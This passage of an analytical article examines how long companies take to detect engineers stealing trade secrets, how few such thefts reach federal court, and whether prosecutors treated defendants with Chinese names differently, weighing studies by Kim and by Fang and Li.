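Only Ding's case has a reported referral date. In the others, the first federal step gives at best the latest date the company could have called the FBI. If Apple's report led to Chen's arrest, Apple must have made it within 11 days of the alert. If xAI reported Li, it did so within 16 days.

For Ghandali, the same reasoning allows a delay of anywhere up to nine months, which is too wide a range to be useful. Google says it alerted law enforcement immediately. If so, nearly all of that time passed after the referral, while agents and prosecutors were deciding what to do. The public dates are also consistent with Google waiting until the following spring, in which case Google was responsible for most of the delay.

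The last stage varies most in length, from no time for Chen to almost five years for Wang. The authorities had to hurry with Chen and Zhang, who were about to fly to China, but not with Wang, who had already left. The length of this stage is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

### Thefts close to a resignation

Researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, who have collected real insider cases for many years, found that many employees who stole intellectual property did so within about a month of leaving. Zhang and Li fit this pattern.

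Ding and Wang would seem to fit the CERT finding too if their employers had looked only at the last files they took. Companies often check what departing employees did in their final weeks, so they will find more thefts from those weeks than from periods they don't examine. The CERT finding is still a good reason to start with those weeks.

Surveys of companies usually report the time to contain an incident, not the detection lag. In the Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey, the average was 81 days. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, paid for the survey and benefits if customers think incidents are common and slow to contain. The average also includes careless mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. An employee who makes such a mistake has no reason to hide it, so a company should be able to contain it faster than a theft like Ding's.

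### How many cases reach court

Two studies have counted prosecutions for trade secret theft and economic espionage. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found 190 cases with 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) found 253 cases with 419 defendants, including 35 companies, through June 2021.

Even counting prosecutions is difficult. The federal courts' electronic records don't include every case, and two districts, including the Central District of California, which covers Los Angeles, don't allow searches by type of charge. Fang and Li found 43 of their cases only through prosecutors' press releases.

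By their count, prosecutors now file about 10 to 15 cases a year nationwide. Technology companies were the victims in 23 percent of Kim's cases, according to *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021). That would be about 44 cases in 24 years, or fewer than two a year. So either very few engineers steal from technology companies, or very few thefts lead to a federal charge.

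Kim found that the average number of defendants per year rose from 9.7 before the Obama administration to 13.1 during it and 16.3 in the first three years of the Trump administration. Guo reported a fall from 105 under Obama to 52 under Trump, but the first figure covers eight years and the second about three and a half.

The share of cases that involve China depends on which crimes one counts. The Justice Department said in 2020 that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Kim found that 46 percent of defendants allegedly stole for people or organizations in China. Only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced an economic espionage charge, so the two figures need not conflict, although Guo presents them as contradictory. The department's figure for trade secret theft was around 60 percent, but the department counted any connection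 with China, a broader measure than Kim's.

Neither study goes past June 2021. Prosecutors charged six people in the table, but only Zhang, Chen and Levandowski fall within the period the studies cover.

### Thefts that leave no record

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Guo that "we don't know the total universe" of people who have committed or attempted economic espionage. Researchers see only those who were caught. This is a serious problem for measuring delay because whether a theft becomes public probably depends on how long it took to detect.

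Suppose ten engineers steal files. Their employers catch three after a week and dismiss them without reporting them, catch three more after 400 days and refer them to the FBI, and never notice the other four. The average detection lag would be 400 days in court records and about 204 days in the employers' records. Nobody could calculate the true average, because four of the thefts have no detection date. The court figure is too high for the six thefts that were detected, but it could be too low for all ten.

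A list of recent cases will also make detection look faster than it is, even if companies have not improved. Among thefts that began in 2025, only those with fairly short lags could be public by October 2026. If an engineer began copying on the same day as Li in July 2025, and his employer took as long to notice as Google took with Ding, the first alert would come in February 2027.

The table also over-represents companies that keep good records. Google could date Ding's first upload because it had logged the transfer. A start-up without such logs might discover a theft but never learn when it began, so it couldn't calculate a detection lag.

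### Charges and sentences by defendants' names

Kim, and separately Fang and Li, studied whether prosecutors treat defendants of Chinese descent differently. Court records don't usually give ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it mainly from names. The Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, sponsored Kim's study. Fang and Li's study is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

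| | Chinese names | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim** | | Western names |
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offenses | 25% | 11% |
| Avoided prison after conviction | 20% | 49% |
| Average sentence | 27 months | 12 months |
| **Fang and Li** | | All other defendants |
| Case dismissed, or defendant acquitted | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| Only probation after conviction | 22% | 46% |
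| Average sentence | 37.1 months | 24.7 months |

The sentencing gap is large in both studies, but neither comparison accounts for the value of the stolen secrets. The sentencing guidelines also recommend a longer sentence if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country. In Fang and Li's data, 75 percent of defendants in China-related cases had Chinese names, compared with 10 percent in cases that allegedly benefited someone in the United States. Where the secrets were going could therefore explain some of the gap.

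That can't explain why more of the cases against defendants with Chinese names failed. Fang and Li interpret the failures with an outcome test. If prosecutors require less evidence to charge one group, more of their cases against that group will fail. Defendants with Chinese names also faced an average of 4.4 trade secret theft counts, compared with 2.6 for others, but both groups were found guilty of about one count on average. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told Guo that the failure rate in Kim's study was strong evidence that charges had been brought on weaker evidence.

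The outcome test has a known weakness. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they think they have at least a 60 percent chance of convicting. In one group, half the cases have a 65 percent chance of conviction and half have a 95 percent chance, so 20 percent fail overall. In the other group, every case has a 65 percent chance, so 35 percent fail, even though prosecutors applied the same standard to both groups. The test needs to compare the weakest cases prosecutors were willing to bring in each group, but researchers usually see only the average conviction rate.

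Fang and Li tried to solve this with a model that economists developed for police searches of cars. In the model, potential thieves respond to the risk of prosecution until every suspect in a group is equally likely to be guilty, so the average case is as strong as the weakest one. This seems more plausible for drivers deciding whether to carry drugs than for engineers deciding whether to steal. Police also stop a car before they know what is in it, whereas prosecutors in a trade secret case have often spent months examining the suspect's devices. Fang and Li also compared cases they considered borderline and got similar results, which supports their conclusion better than the model does.

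The comparison is also complicated by fugitives, whom Fang and Li leave out of the failure rates. Of the 33 fugitives, 24 had Chinese names. If all 33 had stood trial and lost, the failure rates would be 24.4 and 17.4 percent, and the gap would shrink from about 12 percentage points to 7. That assumption is extreme, as the case of Ellen Chen Yeh illustrates. Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee charged in 2008, stayed in China until 2013, and a jury acquitted her of every count after she returned.

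A single decision can also end the cases against several defendants. Prosecutors charged three men with stealing software from Lucent Technologies in 2001. One jumped bail in 2004, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two a year later. Those two dismissals probably reflect one decision, so the gap is based on fewer independent decisions than there are defendants.

The evidence justifies concern about the charging decisions but does not establish prejudice. Kim overstates the finding when he says that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused". As he acknowledges elsewhere in the study, prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty defendant because a judge excluded key evidence.

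### The Justice Department's reply

The department had not responded to Guo's request for comment when her article appeared. Margaret Lewis, a law professor who criticized the China Initiative, summarized the government's position as being that unequal effects do not prove an intent to discriminate. Lewis agreed with that in general but thought the program was fatally flawed even without proof of bias.

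When Matthew Olsen, head of the National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022, he said that grouping cases under that name had fed "a harmful perception that the department applies a lower standard" to cases involving China (WorldECR, 2022). He did not concede that the standard was lower. Changing the name could improve the perception but would not by itself change how much evidence prosecutors require.

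### How a disparity would distort the sample

Press releases make some cases much easier to find than others. Kim found that the department announced charges against 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names but only 51 percent of those with Western names. If there were 100 defendants in each group, defendants with Chinese names would make up 62 percent of a sample drawn from press releases instead of half.

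Five of the seven engineers in the table have Chinese names, and four were allegedly working for, founding or hoping to join companies in China. The table is too small and selective to support any conclusion about who steals trade secrets. It probably leaves out engineers who took files to an American competitor and whose cases attracted less attention.

Unequal searches could also distort the intervals. If companies searched the logs of Chinese-born employees more often, they would catch more of the thieves among them, and sooner. They would catch other thieves later or miss them, and their records would then seem to justify the extra searches. The FBI also has more reason to hurry when a suspect is about to fly to China than when he is joining a local competitor, so cases involving China may reach a search or an arrest faster even if companies reported all cases equally quickly.
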